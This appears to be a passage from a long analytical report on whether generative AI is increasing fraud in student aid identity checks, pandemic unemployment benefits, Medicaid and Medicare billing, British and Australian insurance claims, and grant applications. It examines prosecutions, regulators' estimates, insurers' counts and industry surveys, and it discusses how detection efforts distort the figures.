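An easier first step would be to publish counts that the new system already produces. It separately records the high-risk applicants who passed, failed or never finished the phone check, and the rejections that colleges later overturned. Overturned rejections in the highest-risk group would show directly that the software had wrongly given applicants its highest risk rating, though a high number of unfinished checks would not prove that honest people gave up.

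### Phones, cards and late aid

A high-risk applicant needs a phone or tablet with a camera, which can belong to a parent or counsellor. A laptop won't work. The applicant also needs a current government ID, such as a driving licence, passport, tribal card or permanent resident card. They have only a short time to fetch it and can't pause and come back later. Someone who fills in the form in a school library while their passport is at home will probably fail for that reason alone.

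Even people who have everything they need will sometimes fail the check. The best product in the General Services Administration's trial rejected about one genuine user in ten. At that rate, if the software put 10,000 honest students in the high-risk group, 1,000 might get a rejected form and a message telling them to contact their college. They could then prove their identity in person or on a video call, or in other ways if they are in prison. These options keep many students from losing aid permanently, provided that they understand the message and the college answers before term starts.

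Delay is the better-documented harm. A federal update to fraud protections held up aid notices to some California State University students by several weeks in summer 2026 (Zinshteyn, 2026, *Some Cal State students got financial aid decisions a lot later*). The Department has also twice reprocessed aid records in connection with its fraud checks, according to notices from NASFAA, the association of college aid officers (*ED Reprocesses FAFSA Transactions Due to Fraud Evaluation Issue* and *ED Announces ISIR Reprocessing Related to FAFSA Fraud Detection Process*). Students who don't know how much aid is coming may not be able to commit to rent or a course, and those who enrol late or not at all for that reason won't appear in any count of rejections.

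Fraudsters can exploit exceptions made for people without papers. California's move to universal identity checks ran late partly because verifying students under 18, a growing group at its community colleges, was complicated. Local News Matters reports that some fraudsters were claiming to be underage or homeless to avoid verification. If a college waives the check for every applicant who says they are homeless, fraudsters can easily get through, but if it makes no exceptions, it turns away some of the students who most need the money. One compromise is to let a school counsellor or shelter worker vouch for the student, as NIST's trusted referees can.

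## Public benefits: pandemic losses and recent prosecutions

Fraudsters took far more from US unemployment insurance during the Covid-19 pandemic than they are known to have taken from student aid or class action settlements. Most of the unemployment losses came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the pandemic gives a baseline for mass fraud without generative AI. Prosecutors have since cited AI in several cases of fraud against health programmes.

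### Benefits on a signature

Ordinary unemployment insurance replaces part of an employee's earlier wages. The American Enterprise Institute's *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud in Context* (2024) explains that it doesn't normally cover independent contractors. In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law, which created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) for the self-employed, some gig workers and others outside the usual system. A state could look up an employee's wages and ask the employer about the job, but it often could do neither for a self-employed painter.

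The law also required states to accept applicants' own word about their work history and eligibility, according to *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Congress waived the usual waiting period for a first payment so that money would go out fast, The Washington Times (2022) reported. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Watchdog Finds Self Certification Contributed to Nearly $50 Billion in Improper Pandemic* (2024) says GAO also blamed automatic backdating, which paid people for weeks before they applied.

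These features made each other worse. A thief with a stolen name, birth date and Social Security number could apply as a self-employed painter without work, and no employer could contradict the story. Without a waiting period, the state could pay before the victim heard about the claim. Backdating turned the first payment into a lump sum, so a thief could profit even if the state stopped the claim a week later. The Washington Times reported that stolen-identity scams seemed to predominate, and organised groups, some abroad, ran many of them. Other fraudsters built imitation state websites to collect people's details, or redirected real claimants' benefits to their own accounts.

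The payouts were also large. The CARES Act added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until late July 2020, so ten weeks of payments came to at least $6,000. A hand-forged claim cost $12 in the earlier example, so a fraudster would have broken even if one claim in 500 succeeded. Cutting the cost to $2.10 with AI would have lowered the break-even rate to about one in 2,900, but anyone who could expect better than one success in 500 could already profit without AI.

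PUA paid claimants on self-attestation for about nine months, until Congress changed the rules at the end of 2020. Federal News Network reports that at least 60% of PUA spending went out before then. It places all $131 billion of that spending in 2020, but the Labor Department Office of Inspector General gives almost the same total for the 18 months to September 2021, which fits the 60% figure better. If the Inspector General's dates are right, PUA paid out at least $78 billion before Congress required identity checks.

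### From $5 billion to $135 billion

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud across all unemployment programmes totalled $100 billion to $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023. That is 11% to 15% of everything they paid, which implies total payments of about $900 billion.

To make its estimate, GAO drew a sample of payments, matched them against other federal databases and had staff review them by hand. Reviewers counted a payment as fraudulent only if the recipient was dead or the payment showed several fraud indicators, according to The Washington Times (2023). GAO then used statistical models, including one of claims and economic conditions, to extend the results to all participating states and territories.

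GAO's range is a 95% confidence interval, which accounts for the size and design of the sample, but it is less clear how well it accounts for mistakes in judging individual payments. If one in ten of the payments that GAO counted as fraud were honest, and GAO had missed none, the range would fall to roughly $90 billion to $120 billion. The Labor Department thought the estimate was probably too high, objected to the small sample, and wanted GAO to call the result "fraud risk". A GAO director said in Federal News Network's *This line of federal improper spending is among the most galling* that the figure was likely too low because GAO couldn't sample from a full picture of the fraud.

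Earlier estimates were lower mainly because they lacked a proper estimate for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Up to $135 Billion in Pandemic Unemployment Fraud and Still Counting*. GAO found higher fraud rates in PUA than in the other programmes.

| Who counted | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| States, payments to March 2023 | $5.3 billion | Overpayments that states had classed as fraud |
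| GAO, December 2022 | Over $60 billion | The low end of the 2021 fraud rate in regular unemployment insurance, extrapolated |
| Labor Department inspector general, February 2023 | Over $76 billion | Money likely paid to fraudsters |
| GAO, September 2023 | $100–135 billion | Sampled payments with fraud indicators, extrapolated, including PUA |

The states' figure is 4% to 5% of GAO's latest estimate, and the $1.2 billion that states had recovered from fraudsters is about 1% of it. States have to investigate a case before they can class it as fraud, and they had millions of claims to get through. Prosecutors were even further behind. According to GAO, the Labor Department inspector general's investigations had led to just over 1,200 indictments or initial charges by January 2023, and the office was opening more than 100 new matters a week.

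Congress and the agencies designed the relief loans for businesses in much the same way. Several agencies let individuals and businesses certify their own information and paid them without first verifying identity or eligibility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments in Pandemic Assistance Programs*. The Small Business Administration ran the two main loan programs. Its inspector general estimated in June 2023 that more than $200 billion, at least 17% of the money, had gone to potentially fraudulent borrowers. The agency put likely fraud at about $36 billion. Much of the gap arises because the inspector general counted loans with fraud indicators, while the agency counted loans that still looked fraudulent after review.

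### Identity checks and falling claims

States added checks throughout the pandemic. GAO surveyed state agencies in spring 2023, and 47 states and the District of Columbia responded. Fewer than 48% had checked applicants' internet addresses in April 2020, and over 85% did so at some point while PUA was running. This was an obvious check because the inspector general had found many cases where hundreds of false claims came from a single internet address. States also hired identity verification companies, compared claims with Social Security and motor vehicle records, and looked for bank accounts that appeared on several claims.

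Officials in 14 states told GAO that new or expanded controls had helped. They are well placed to judge, but they were assessing their own work, and GAO did not verify the states' reports of when they used each control or on which claims.

The fall in claims after a state introduces an identity check can easily overstate how much fraud the check prevented. Suppose new claims drop by 40,000 a week, from 50,000 to 10,000. Perhaps 8,000 of the missing claims would have disappeared anyway as businesses reopened, 5,000 came from honest people who couldn't complete the check, and 7,000 were repeat attempts using names the state had already refused. That leaves 20,000 false claims. If the old controls would have caught half of them, the new check prevented 10,000 false payments a week, a quarter of the fall. Some of those fraudsters probably then filed in a state that hadn't yet added the check.

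A count of new claims also misses much of the money lost to fraud. GAO found that some states applied new controls only to new claims, not to people they had already approved. For example, a state that was paying 100,000 false claims at $300 a week when it introduced such a check could see new claims fall by 80% and still lose $30 million a week. The count would also miss honest people who failed a check on benefits they were already receiving, and who might not have had enough savings to wait for an appeal.

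States introduced checks in different months, so researchers could compare the states. If claims jumped in states without a check just after their neighbours adopted one, some of the fraud had moved there. Comparing total benefits paid, instead of new claims, would also show whether a state had dealt with the false claims already in its system.

### Client notes written on request

In the cases where AI is mentioned, the claimants are instead businesses that bill Medicaid or Medicare for care or help they say they have provided. Medicaid is the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and Medicare is the federal insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. Both usually pay on the provider's statement and may ask for supporting records later. In many false claims, the patient is real and only the service is made up.

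At least four such cases announced in 2025 and 2026 involve generative AI. In the table, "paid" means money that reached the people or businesses that billed.

| Case | What AI made | Check it was meant to satisfy | Billed | Paid | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson and Brown, Minnesota | Client notes | Insurers asking for records | $3.5 million | About $3.5 million | Guilty pleas, February 2026 |
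| Brilliant Minds, Minnesota | Client records | Insurers asking for records | Not given | $2.2 million | Guilty pleas, July 2026 |
| Charolia and others, Illinois | Recordings of patients agreeing to receive Covid tests | Medicare's rule that patients must ask for the tests | $703 million, including other products | $418 million, including other products | Alleged, June 2025 |
| Bhimani, Illinois | Recordings of the same kind | The same rule | $342 million | $240 million | Alleged, June 2026 |

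Both Minnesota cases concern Housing Stabilization Services, a Medicaid programme that helped people with disabilities find and keep a home. The state expected it to cost about $2.6 million a year, but by 2024 it cost more than $100 million. The state has since closed it. The Sahan Journal reports that a senior Justice Department official blamed large-scale fraud for the growth, although the forecast may have been too low even for honest demand.

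Anthony Jefferson and Lester Brown travelled from Philadelphia to Minneapolis to sign up people at homeless shelters and in subsidised housing, then billed for help they never gave. When insurers asked for documents, they made up emails about clients and used ChatGPT to create client notes, according to the IRS's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud* (2026). Brown had generally kept no notes, although the rules required them, and Jefferson signed some notes with the names of employees he had invented, according to the IRS's *Six additional defendants charged, one defendant pleads guilty in ongoing fraud schemes*. The charges give $3.5 million as the amount claimed, but the plea announcement gives it as the amount stolen, so either the programme paid nearly everything or officials used one figure for both.

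The four men behind Brilliant Minds Services, in St Paul, signed up about 350 people. They used ChatGPT when asked to support their claims, according to the Justice Department's *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud*.

In both cases, AI was used only after the insurers had started asking questions, so it wasn't what persuaded the programme to pay. Jefferson and Brown started billing in February 2022 and Brilliant Minds in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Neither announcement explains what first drew the insurers' attention or mentions anyone recognising the notes as machine-written. The head of criminal investigation at the IRS, the US tax agency, said that agents in the Jefferson case had "followed the money" and analysed data.

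ChatGPT probably saved these men some tedious work, but they probably didn't need it. Jefferson and Brown took about $15,000 for each client, and Brilliant Minds about $6,000, so either business could have paid someone to write a few pages of notes by hand. AI may have helped them meet the insurer's deadline and write 30 sets of notes that didn't all read alike.

Other defendants allegedly committed fraud without AI. In an Arizona Medicaid case from 2025, clinics gave auditors false therapy notes, according to the Justice Department's *2025 National HCF Case Summaries* (2025), which doesn't mention AI. The state paid about $564 million on the claims, roughly 100 times what the two Minnesota groups took combined. In an Illinois Medicaid case from June 2026, the founder of a counselling company is accused of directing staff to create fake records, including for patients who had died. Illinois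 had paid the company about $75 million.

### Recorded consent

From April 2022 to May 2023, Medicare paid for up to eight home Covid tests a month for each person covered. Providers could send tests only to people who asked for them, and had to document each request. A recorded phone call could serve as documentation, and an auditor normally has no sample of the patient's voice to compare it with. In February 2023 Medicare also gave providers an extra year to bill for tests they had already supplied. After that long, many patients might not have remembered whether they had asked for any.

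The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Ruknuddin “Rick” Charolia* (2025), the indictment in the larger case, describes a call centre in Pakistan that allegedly obtained Medicare numbers by hacking websites, scraping public ones and advertising free health products. Prosecutors allege that its owners sold those numbers to US laboratories, along with fabricated records and fake recordings, some made with AI, of patients appearing to agree to tests. It isn't clear whether the recordings were meant to deceive the laboratories or to give them something to show Medicare. The indictment alleges that the sellers knew the recordings would support false claims, but that doesn't establish what each laboratory knew.

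Nobody has published the share of the $703 million in this case that involved an AI-generated recording, so the full figure can't be treated as AI fraud. It covers braces and genetic tests as well as Covid tests, and the Justice Department's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in Charges Against 324 Individuals* describes only consent for the Covid tests as "sometimes even faked" with AI. *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, refers more loosely to recordings of people agreeing to "certain products". The government had seized about $44.7 million, 11% of the money paid.

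The case against Amirali Bhimani is narrower, since all the claims were for Covid tests. Prosecutors allege that Bhimani sold patients' details to laboratories, and that Bhimani and others gave at least one laboratory fake recordings that the recordings' source had said were made with AI. Medicare paid the laboratories about $240 million in less than six months, according to the Justice Department's *United States Attorney Andrew S. Boutros Announces Charges Against Two Chicago-Area Defendants* (2026). Prosecutors brought both cases in the same federal district and haven't indicated whether the claims overlap, so adding the totals could count some money twice.

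The Justice Department's *Case Summaries* (2026) describes a separate Florida case with about 152,000 false claims and $14.4 million in payments, or $95 a claim. At that rate, $240 million would be about 2.5 million claims. If an actor needed three minutes to fake each call, recording them all would take about 126,000 hours, or around 60 people working full-time for a year. Software makes that volume feasible. But a fraudster only needs recordings for the claims that somebody is likely to inspect, and the Florida defendant is accused of selling access to lists of patients, with no mention of recordings.

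The Illinois announcements don't explain how investigators caught either scheme. In Operation Gold Rush, a much larger case over urinary catheters and other equipment, analysts noticed abnormal billing, according to CMS. Medicare paid only about $41 million of the $4.45 billion it was due to pay, although private insurers that top up Medicare paid about another $900 million. The group had allegedly used the stolen identities of more than a million people, and even a convincing document for each of them would not have made the volume of catheters look more normal.

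Generated evidence also doesn't replace the people a scheme needs. As with the student aid refunds, getting paid in the Charolia case depended on people willing to put their names on an account. The indictment alleges that the organisers recruited stand-in owners for laboratories and equipment companies and had them open bank accounts to receive insurers' cheques. The organisers allegedly warned the laboratories' owners that they might have to leave the country if an insurer audited them.

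### From cases to rates

The guilty pleas are strong evidence that people have used a chatbot to answer an insurer's request for records. Court records on settlements contain no comparable evidence. The two Illinois cases are weaker evidence because they are still allegations, but prosecutors describe a specific use of AI that they will have to prove if they rely on it at trial.

None of this shows how common AI-assisted fraud is. When the Justice Department announced the Brilliant Minds pleas, it described AI as part of a "burgeoning trend" in health care fraud but gave no count of cases. Both Minnesota cases came out of the same investigation of one badly abused programme. Reported cases could also rise because investigators ask about AI more often, or because press officers have learned that mentioning it gets attention.

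Prosecutions undercount AI use for at least two reasons. Prosecutors must prove that a note was false but rarely need to establish whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, so some cases that don't mention AI may have involved it. A generated record that satisfies the auditor may also end the inquiry, so the most successful uses are the least likely to reach court. Prosecutions can miss most fraud, as the pandemic showed. Even if each of the roughly 1,200 people charged by January 2023 had stolen $1 million, they would account for only about 1% of GAO's estimate. All four AI cases are American, so they are a poor guide to other countries' benefit systems.

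Prosecutions also lag behind the fraud. The four schemes ran, or are alleged to have run, mostly between 2022 and 2025, and prosecutors announced the cases between June 2025 and July 2026. Someone who began submitting false claims with this year's AI tools would probably not appear in court before 2028.

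## Insurers' fraud counts and industry surveys

Several large British insurers publish annual figures on the fraud they detect, and these already cover 2025 and part of 2026. The figures count cases that the insurers' own staff judged false or suspect, and most of those cases never reach a court.

### From a phone photo to a payment

A driver who scrapes a bumper can describe the accident in the insurer's app and upload a photograph of the damage and a garage's invoice. A handler or a program checks that the policy was in force, that the damage fits the description and that the price looks normal. If the sum is small, the insurer often pays without anyone seeing the car. Claims for a burst pipe work the same way with a photograph of the ceiling, and claims for a holiday illness with a scanned hospital bill. Loss adjusters, who assess damage for insurers, still visit the expensive cases, but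 sending an inspector to every £2,000 claim would not pay for itself, according to Insurance Times.

A false claim of this kind used to need a damaged object, or at least an old photograph of one, so fraudsters reused pictures. Andrew Gill, who runs counter-fraud work at the Insurance Council of Australia, describes gangs that submit claims to several insurers using the same vehicles and damage photos (Wood, *Sword of Damocles falls*). Insurers can easily catch these gangs by comparing files. Image editors make such reuse unnecessary, since each claim can have a new picture and a matching invoice.

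Insurers know much less about third parties than about their own customers. A third party is someone who claims that an insurer's customer damaged their property. Allianz UK found fraudsters exploiting this gap. In one case, according to Insurance Business' *UK brokers are not prepared for an AI fraud crisis*, they copied a picture of a tradesman's van from his company's social media page, used AI to add a crack to the bumper, and claimed £1,000 for repairs that never happened.

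Medical records are harder to judge than car damage because the treatment may have happened thousands of miles away. The City of London Police describe a defendant who pleaded guilty to a travel insurance fraud that used fabricated documents for medical treatment in the Caribbean. A claims handler in London knows little about what a bill from a small Caribbean clinic should look like, and this was true before AI.

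### Invented losses and inflated ones

The van claim was entirely invented, but fraudsters far more often exaggerate a real loss. Exaggerated loss was the most common type of fraud that British insurers detected in 2024, at £466 million, or 40% of the total by value, according to the Association of British Insurers (ABI). AI suits this kind of fraud well. *The new face of insurance fraud?*, by the software company SAS, calls the results "hybrid" images, such as a genuine photograph of a scratched bumper with the scratch made worse. Most of the picture is real, so a handler or detector has less to find.

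The costs also differ, because a policyholder who inflates a claim already has an identity and a payment account. In the earlier $30 example, these made up most of the remaining cost of a false claim once receipts became nearly free.

Customers who inflate a claim risk losing the honest part of it. Suppose a leak did £1,500 of damage and the customer claims £2,000. If the insurer refuses the whole claim on discovering the lie, the customer risks £1,500 to gain £500, which is worthwhile on average only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. Many policies allow total refusal. One livestock policy that Zurich underwrote, quoted in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5976515*, treats false documents as fraud "whether or not the claim is itself genuine". But Debevoise explains that, in practice, insurers often pay the undisputed amount and deny only the inflated portion when they can't prove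 deliberate deception, partly because a customer with a real loss may sue. A customer who expects that treatment risks none of the £1,500 by claiming £2,000.

Some insurers worry that chatbots push otherwise honest people into fraud. Karl Parr, a claims director at Axa, has warned that AI-assisted claims risk making fraud seem normal (Hughes, 2026, *Axa's Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud*). The day after that report, the same trade magazine ran an editorial, *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters* (Hughes, 2026). A chatbot asked to strengthen a claim letter might add a detail that never happened or suggest a loss the claimant hadn't thought of, and the claimant might sign it because it sounds right.

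Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The closest data come from South Korean insurers and cover complaints, not claims. The insurers received 15,996 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 19.3% from a year earlier, and about two-thirds were disputes over payouts. Insiders told The Korea Times (2026) that AI was making the submissions longer and more complex, but the firms couldn't reliably tell how many people had used it. A long complaint may also be true. Researchers would learn more by showing several hundred people the same staged accident, having half of them write the claim with a chatbot, and counting the details that weren't in the accident.

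Even before generative AI, 48% of consumers in an Axa survey thought it acceptable to claim with someone else's receipt, according to Insurance Times' *False home insurance claims rise 17% year-on-year*.

### What the insurers counted

In June, Aviva (2026), one of Britain's largest insurers, announced that it had found a record of more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. The total included claims from Direct Line, a rival that Aviva bought in July 2025, for the first time. *Aviva thwarts over 6,000 fraud attempts in first six months of 2025* (Araullo) reports that Aviva stopped just over 6,000 claims worth a little over £60 million in the first half of the year, before the purchase. Doubling that gives about £120 million for the full year, so about half of the £233 million probably came from adding Direct Line's claims.

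Excluding Direct Line, the value of detected motor fraud still rose 39%, and that of liability fraud rose 32% on a stable number of cases. Aviva attributes these increases to inflated repair bills, replacement car hire, injuries and lost earnings, and to professionals who attach themselves to claims and add costs. It says separately that a growing number of claims, particularly in motor insurance, come with AI-generated images or manipulated documents, but it does not give the number or share of such claims or explain how its staff decide that an image is AI-generated.

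The OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, supplies the missing figure by attributing the whole "over £230 million" to AI-made scenes and documents. Aviva had not said this, but anyone who collects AI incidents from the database will now find one recorded at £230 million.

| Who counted | Period | Cases | Value | Average |
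|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviva, with Direct Line | 2025 | 18,400 | £233 million | £12,700 |
| Allianz UK | 2025 | 34,200 | £174 million | £5,100 |
| Zurich UK | 12 months to autumn 2026 | 4,359 | £109.3 million | £25,100 |
| ABI members together | 2025 | 93,900 | £1.34 billion | £14,300 |

The Zurich figures come from *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026), and the Allianz figures from *Allianz UK prevents almost £174m in fraud in 2025 record* (Insurance Age). The averages differ fivefold, mostly because the companies insure and count different things. Injury and liability claims made up about 65% of fraud by value in an earlier Zurich count (Zurich, 2025), and most of those claims don't involve a doctored photo of a bumper. Allianz's cases include a broker who diverted customers' payments.

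Allianz's figures also vary widely with the period chosen. In September 2025 the company reported that detected fraud had risen 34% in the first half of the year, to £92.6 million (Garlick, 2025, *Allianz turns to AI to tackle huge spike in insurance fraud*). The full-year rise was 10.5%. Unless Allianz revised its figures in between, detected fraud in the second half was about 7% lower than a year before.

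### The national totals

British insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims in 2025, 2.7% fewer than in 2024, but the value of those claims rose 14% to £1.34 billion, as Hughes (2026) reports in *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts*. Motor fraud rose only from 51,700 cases to 51,900, and its value grew by £49 million. More than two-thirds of the overall increase in value therefore came from other kinds of insurance, although Aviva reports seeing AI images mainly in motor claims.

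If AI mainly made fraud easier to attempt, one would expect many more small false claims, rather than the fewer, larger ones in insurers' counts. But insurers examine small claims least, so the totals could leave out many successful £300 fakes.

The counts are also rough. The ABI first gave 84,400 cases for 2023, then revised the figure to 88,100, an increase of more than 4%. For 2024, its website gives over 98,400, while Insurance News' *UK industry on offensive as fraud costs climb* reported more than 96,500. The 2.7% fall for 2025 is correct only when measured from the lower figure. That fall is smaller than the revision to the 2023 count, so it's safest to say the number of detected cases was roughly flat. More than a decade ago, insurers were detecting 335 false claims a day, according to Action Fraud's *Home cheat home*. The 2025 rate was 257 a day.

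The ABI's announcement of the 2024 figures mentions AI once, in a comment by its head of fraud that fraudsters are more agile, "aided by AI". No count of AI-aided fraud supports the comment.

Australian insurers have gone furthest in counting fraud jointly. Wood reports that they detected roughly A$250 million of fraud in motor, home and contents insurance in the latest year, plus A$50 million through joint work that the Insurance Council runs. In the combined records of several insurers, one claimant's house had been struck by lightning 41 times. No single insurer could have noticed this, and finding it required no image analysis. Gill calls the country's organised criminals "very organised but not particularly sophisticated" and considers recycled claims a more pressing problem than deepfakes.

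The Australian totals are no easier to compare over time. The Insurance Council of Australia's *Insurance industry boosts fight against fraud and scams* (2024) reported A$560 million of opportunistic motor and property fraud detected in 2023. That figure and the A$300 million figure must cover different things, because it is implausible that fraud nearly halved while cooperation improved.

Wood also reports that Australian insurers detect fraud in about 1% of claims, compared with 5% in Britain, and infers that much fraud goes unnoticed in Australia. The 5% is hard to reconcile with the ABI's total of 93,900, which would imply fewer than 1.9 million claims, because British insurers almost certainly handle more. Even if both rates were right, the difference could mean that Australians commit less fraud.

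### Why better checks look like more fraud

Detected fraud is the number of false claims multiplied by the share that insurers catch, plus any honest claims they wrongly count as false. For example, if an insurer receives a million claims a year, of which 40,000 are false, and it catches half of those and miscounts no honest claims, it will report 20,000 cases of fraud.

| | False claims | Share caught | Detected fraud |
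|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40,000 | 25% | 10,000 |
| Second year, better software, same fraud | 40,000 | 35% | 14,000 |
| Second year, more fraud, better fakes | 60,000 | 15% | 9,000 |

In the middle row, the insurer could announce a 40% rise in detected fraud in a year when fraud didn't change. In the bottom row, fraud grew by half and the false claims that got through rose from 30,000 to 51,000, but detected fraud fell. Aviva credits its investment in data and specialist teams with catching more fraud earlier. That is probably true, and it is why Aviva's record can't show how much fraud there is. Allianz (2026) lists voice analytics and machine learning among its methods.

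An insurer that buys software for spotting AI-generated images will start finding them, and an earlier count of zero may only mean that nobody had looked. Some of the images it finds will be genuine pictures that honest customers sharpened with AI. A fraudster who used AI to forge an invoice might have done it by hand a few years ago, so a count of detected fakes can't show how much fraud wouldn't have happened without AI.

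Matt Gilham, a fraud consultant, told Insurance Times that the true frequency of fraudulent evidence, particularly documents, is "still not consistently quantified". To measure it, insurers would need to thoroughly investigate a random sample of paid claims each year, for example by phoning the garage, inspecting the car or asking the hospital. They would record whether the loss was real, how much the claim was inflated and, where possible, how the evidence was made. They would also need to investigate a sample of refused claims, to count the honest claimants among them, and use the same method every year.

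If 40 claims in a sample of 2,000 paid claims turned out to be false, the rate among all paid claims would be somewhere between 1.4% and 2.7%. At £200 an investigation, the sample would cost £400,000, less than the £638,000 of fraud that Aviva says it detects every day. To tell whether a rise from 2% to 2.5% was due to chance, insurers would need about 14,000 investigations a year. That would cost £2.8 million, which is manageable for a whole industry but a lot for one company. GAO's estimate of pandemic unemployment fraud also relied on sampling payments, whether or not anyone had suspected them.

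An easier improvement would be to publish fraud per thousand claims instead of only the total. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, already publishes how often customers claim on many kinds of policy and what share of claims insurers accept.

### What surveys can add

Verisk (2026), which sells fraud analytics to insurers, commissioned two American surveys in December 2025 and January 2026. One polled 1,000 adults who own a phone, computer or tablet, and the other polled 300 claims professionals, all managers or above.

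In the survey, 36% of consumers, and 55% of Gen Z, said they were at least somewhat likely to support a claim with a "small edit" that the insurer's rules forbid. That wording covers both harmless and dishonest edits, but the answers to another question, about which edits people find acceptable, distinguish between the two.

| Edit | Share who find it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Adjusting brightness or contrast to show damage | 52% |
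| Repairing a blurry photo to show damage | 41% |
| Cropping out the background | 39% |
| Exaggerating the damage | 15% |
| Creating a photo of damage that didn't occur | 13% |
| Altering amounts on an invoice or receipt | 11% |

Much of the 36% could therefore be people who would brighten a photograph. Even the 13% is probably too high, because some respondents to any survey tick boxes without reading them, and it is odd that almost as many people accept inventing damage as exaggerating it. Approving of fraud is also very different from committing it. Still, if one customer in 20 really were willing to invent a loss, the honest majority's habits would protect insurers less than they used to, because inventing one now takes seconds.

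Among the claims managers, 98% agreed that AI editing tools are fuelling a rise in digital media fraud, and 99% had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documentation. Neither result shows how common such fraud is, and the 99% includes any manager who has seen even one altered document. Two-thirds thought such fraud often goes undetected, yet 58% were very confident that they could detect edits to real photos. The experiments on reviewers and detectors described earlier give little support for that confidence.

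Verisk has an interest in insurers feeling threatened, so the survey answers that don't help it sell anything deserve more weight. Of the managers, 38% complained that detection tools miss too many frauds and 35% that they raise too many false alarms. The survey also found that 53% believed at least half of the customers who alter photos or documents don't realise it may count as fraud. That is only the managers' opinion, but it fits Axa's worry about honest claimants, so a plain warning on the upload screen would be worth testing.

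Other sellers' figures have similar gaps. LexisNexis, which sells screening data, found a "strong fraud marker" on one in a hundred applications in recent tests, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The tests covered applications for insurance rather than claims, and without follow-up nobody knows how many of the flagged applicants were lying.

#### Expense receipts

The closest thing to a measurement of AI's share of fraud comes from employees' expense claims. AppZen, whose software checks these claims, told the Financial Times in October 2025 that AI-made receipts were about 14% of the fraudulent documents it had found that September, compared with none a year earlier. The rise is believable because in March 2025 OpenAI released an image model that could draw convincing receipts, but AppZen may also have become better at recognising such receipts.

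The 14% is a share of detected fakes, so it doesn't show that fraud grew. If the AI receipts came on top of an unchanged number of other fakes, the total rose by about 16%. If they replaced fakes that employees would have made anyway, the total didn't rise. The rate also doesn't apply to insurance, because an employer can compare a receipt with the company card and sack the person who forged it.

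### Responses, and whether they work

Every insurer in Verisk's survey had taken some action against digital media fraud in the past year. The most common were staff training (54%) and new guidance for adjusters (51%), and the survey gives no measured results for either.

*Metadata checks* examine the hidden record of when, where and with what device someone took a photograph. Gilham notes that insurers' own systems can strip out this record as customers submit their files, so the evidence may be gone before anyone checks it. Debevoise suggests asking for the native files, which would solve this problem when customers still have them. Metadata can also be missing for innocent reasons, since sending a file through a messaging app usually removes it.

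*Live capture* means the customer films the damage during a video call or inside the insurer's app instead of uploading a picture. This gives fraudsters less time to edit the images, though the Czech trial of injected face swaps suggests a determined fraudster could interfere with a live feed too. None of the insurers discussed here has published how many false claims live capture stopped or how many honest customers gave up.

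*Data sharing* has the best results so far, though they are reported only as totals. The A$50 million from Australia's joint work is fraud that individual insurers had presumably missed. According to ITIJ, the council has since begun moving members to a shared platform, built with the technology firms Shift and EXL, that looks for patterns across insurers before they pay. Verisk advertises that its sharing platform saved one insurer £500,000 in a single case, but a seller would pick its example from its best cases. In the US, only 27% of Verisk's respondents called the industry's sharing strong and highly effective. Sharing works best against reused photographs, which will be fewer when fraudsters make a new picture for every claim. Fraudsters will still need phone numbers, addresses and bank accounts, so those are better to match.

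*Inspecting a random sample* of small claims would measure the fraud that screening misses. Only 44% of the insurers in Verisk's survey used manual review at all, and 42% of those reviewed only suspicious submissions, which can't provide that measurement. Inspecting one £2,000 claim in ten would cost a tenth as much as visiting every claimant. It wouldn't deter much fraud by itself, because the chance of discovery would be below 25%, and the customer with £1,500 of real damage would still come out ahead on average by inflating the claim.

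Disputes over evidence are likely to become harder for both insurers and claimants. Gilham reports that claimants are starting to challenge insurers' digital evidence as AI-made, so an insurer with genuine footage of a staged crash may have to prove where it came from. Of the claims managers Verisk surveyed, 45% expected insurers to demand stricter proof of loss within three to five years, and 35% expected claims to take longer. Among consumers, 36% worried that a legitimate claim would be denied because its photos were mistaken for fakes, the second most common worry, just behind higher premiums.

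## Grant applications: volume and deception

Unlike an insurance claim, a grant proposal describes future work, so it can be poor without being false. Writing a research proposal can take weeks, and that effort used to give funders some protection by deterring people who doubted their chances, much as the effort of forging a receipt deterred people with small claims.

Generative AI reduces the work of writing a grant application, so honest researchers may apply more often. Other people may submit fluent proposals with hardly any thought behind them, and fraudsters may invent applicants, organisations, results or partners. Only these inventions are fraud, but funders publish a single total that includes all three kinds of application.

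### Application counts

The table covers the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research; UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), its broader British counterpart; and two European schemes, the Marie Curie postdoctoral fellowships and European Research Council (ERC) grants.

| Scheme | Earlier count | Later count | Change | Share funded in the later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
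| NIH research project grants | 51,883 (2023) | 62,592 (2025) | +21% | 13.0% |
| UKRI, applications assessed | 15,436 (2017–18) | 30,550 (2024–25) | +98% | 19% |
| Marie Curie fellowships | 10,360 (2024) | 17,066 (2025) | +65% | 9.6% |
| ERC Starting Grants (early career) | 4,807 (2025) | 7,710 (2026) | +60% | about 4.8%, expected |
| ERC Advanced Grants (senior) | 2,534 (2024) | 3,458 (2026) | +36% | about 8.5%, expected |

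The American figures come from NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) and the British ones from UKRI (2025). The Marie Curie counts come from the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025), and the ERC counts from announcements by the ERC (2026) and The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026).

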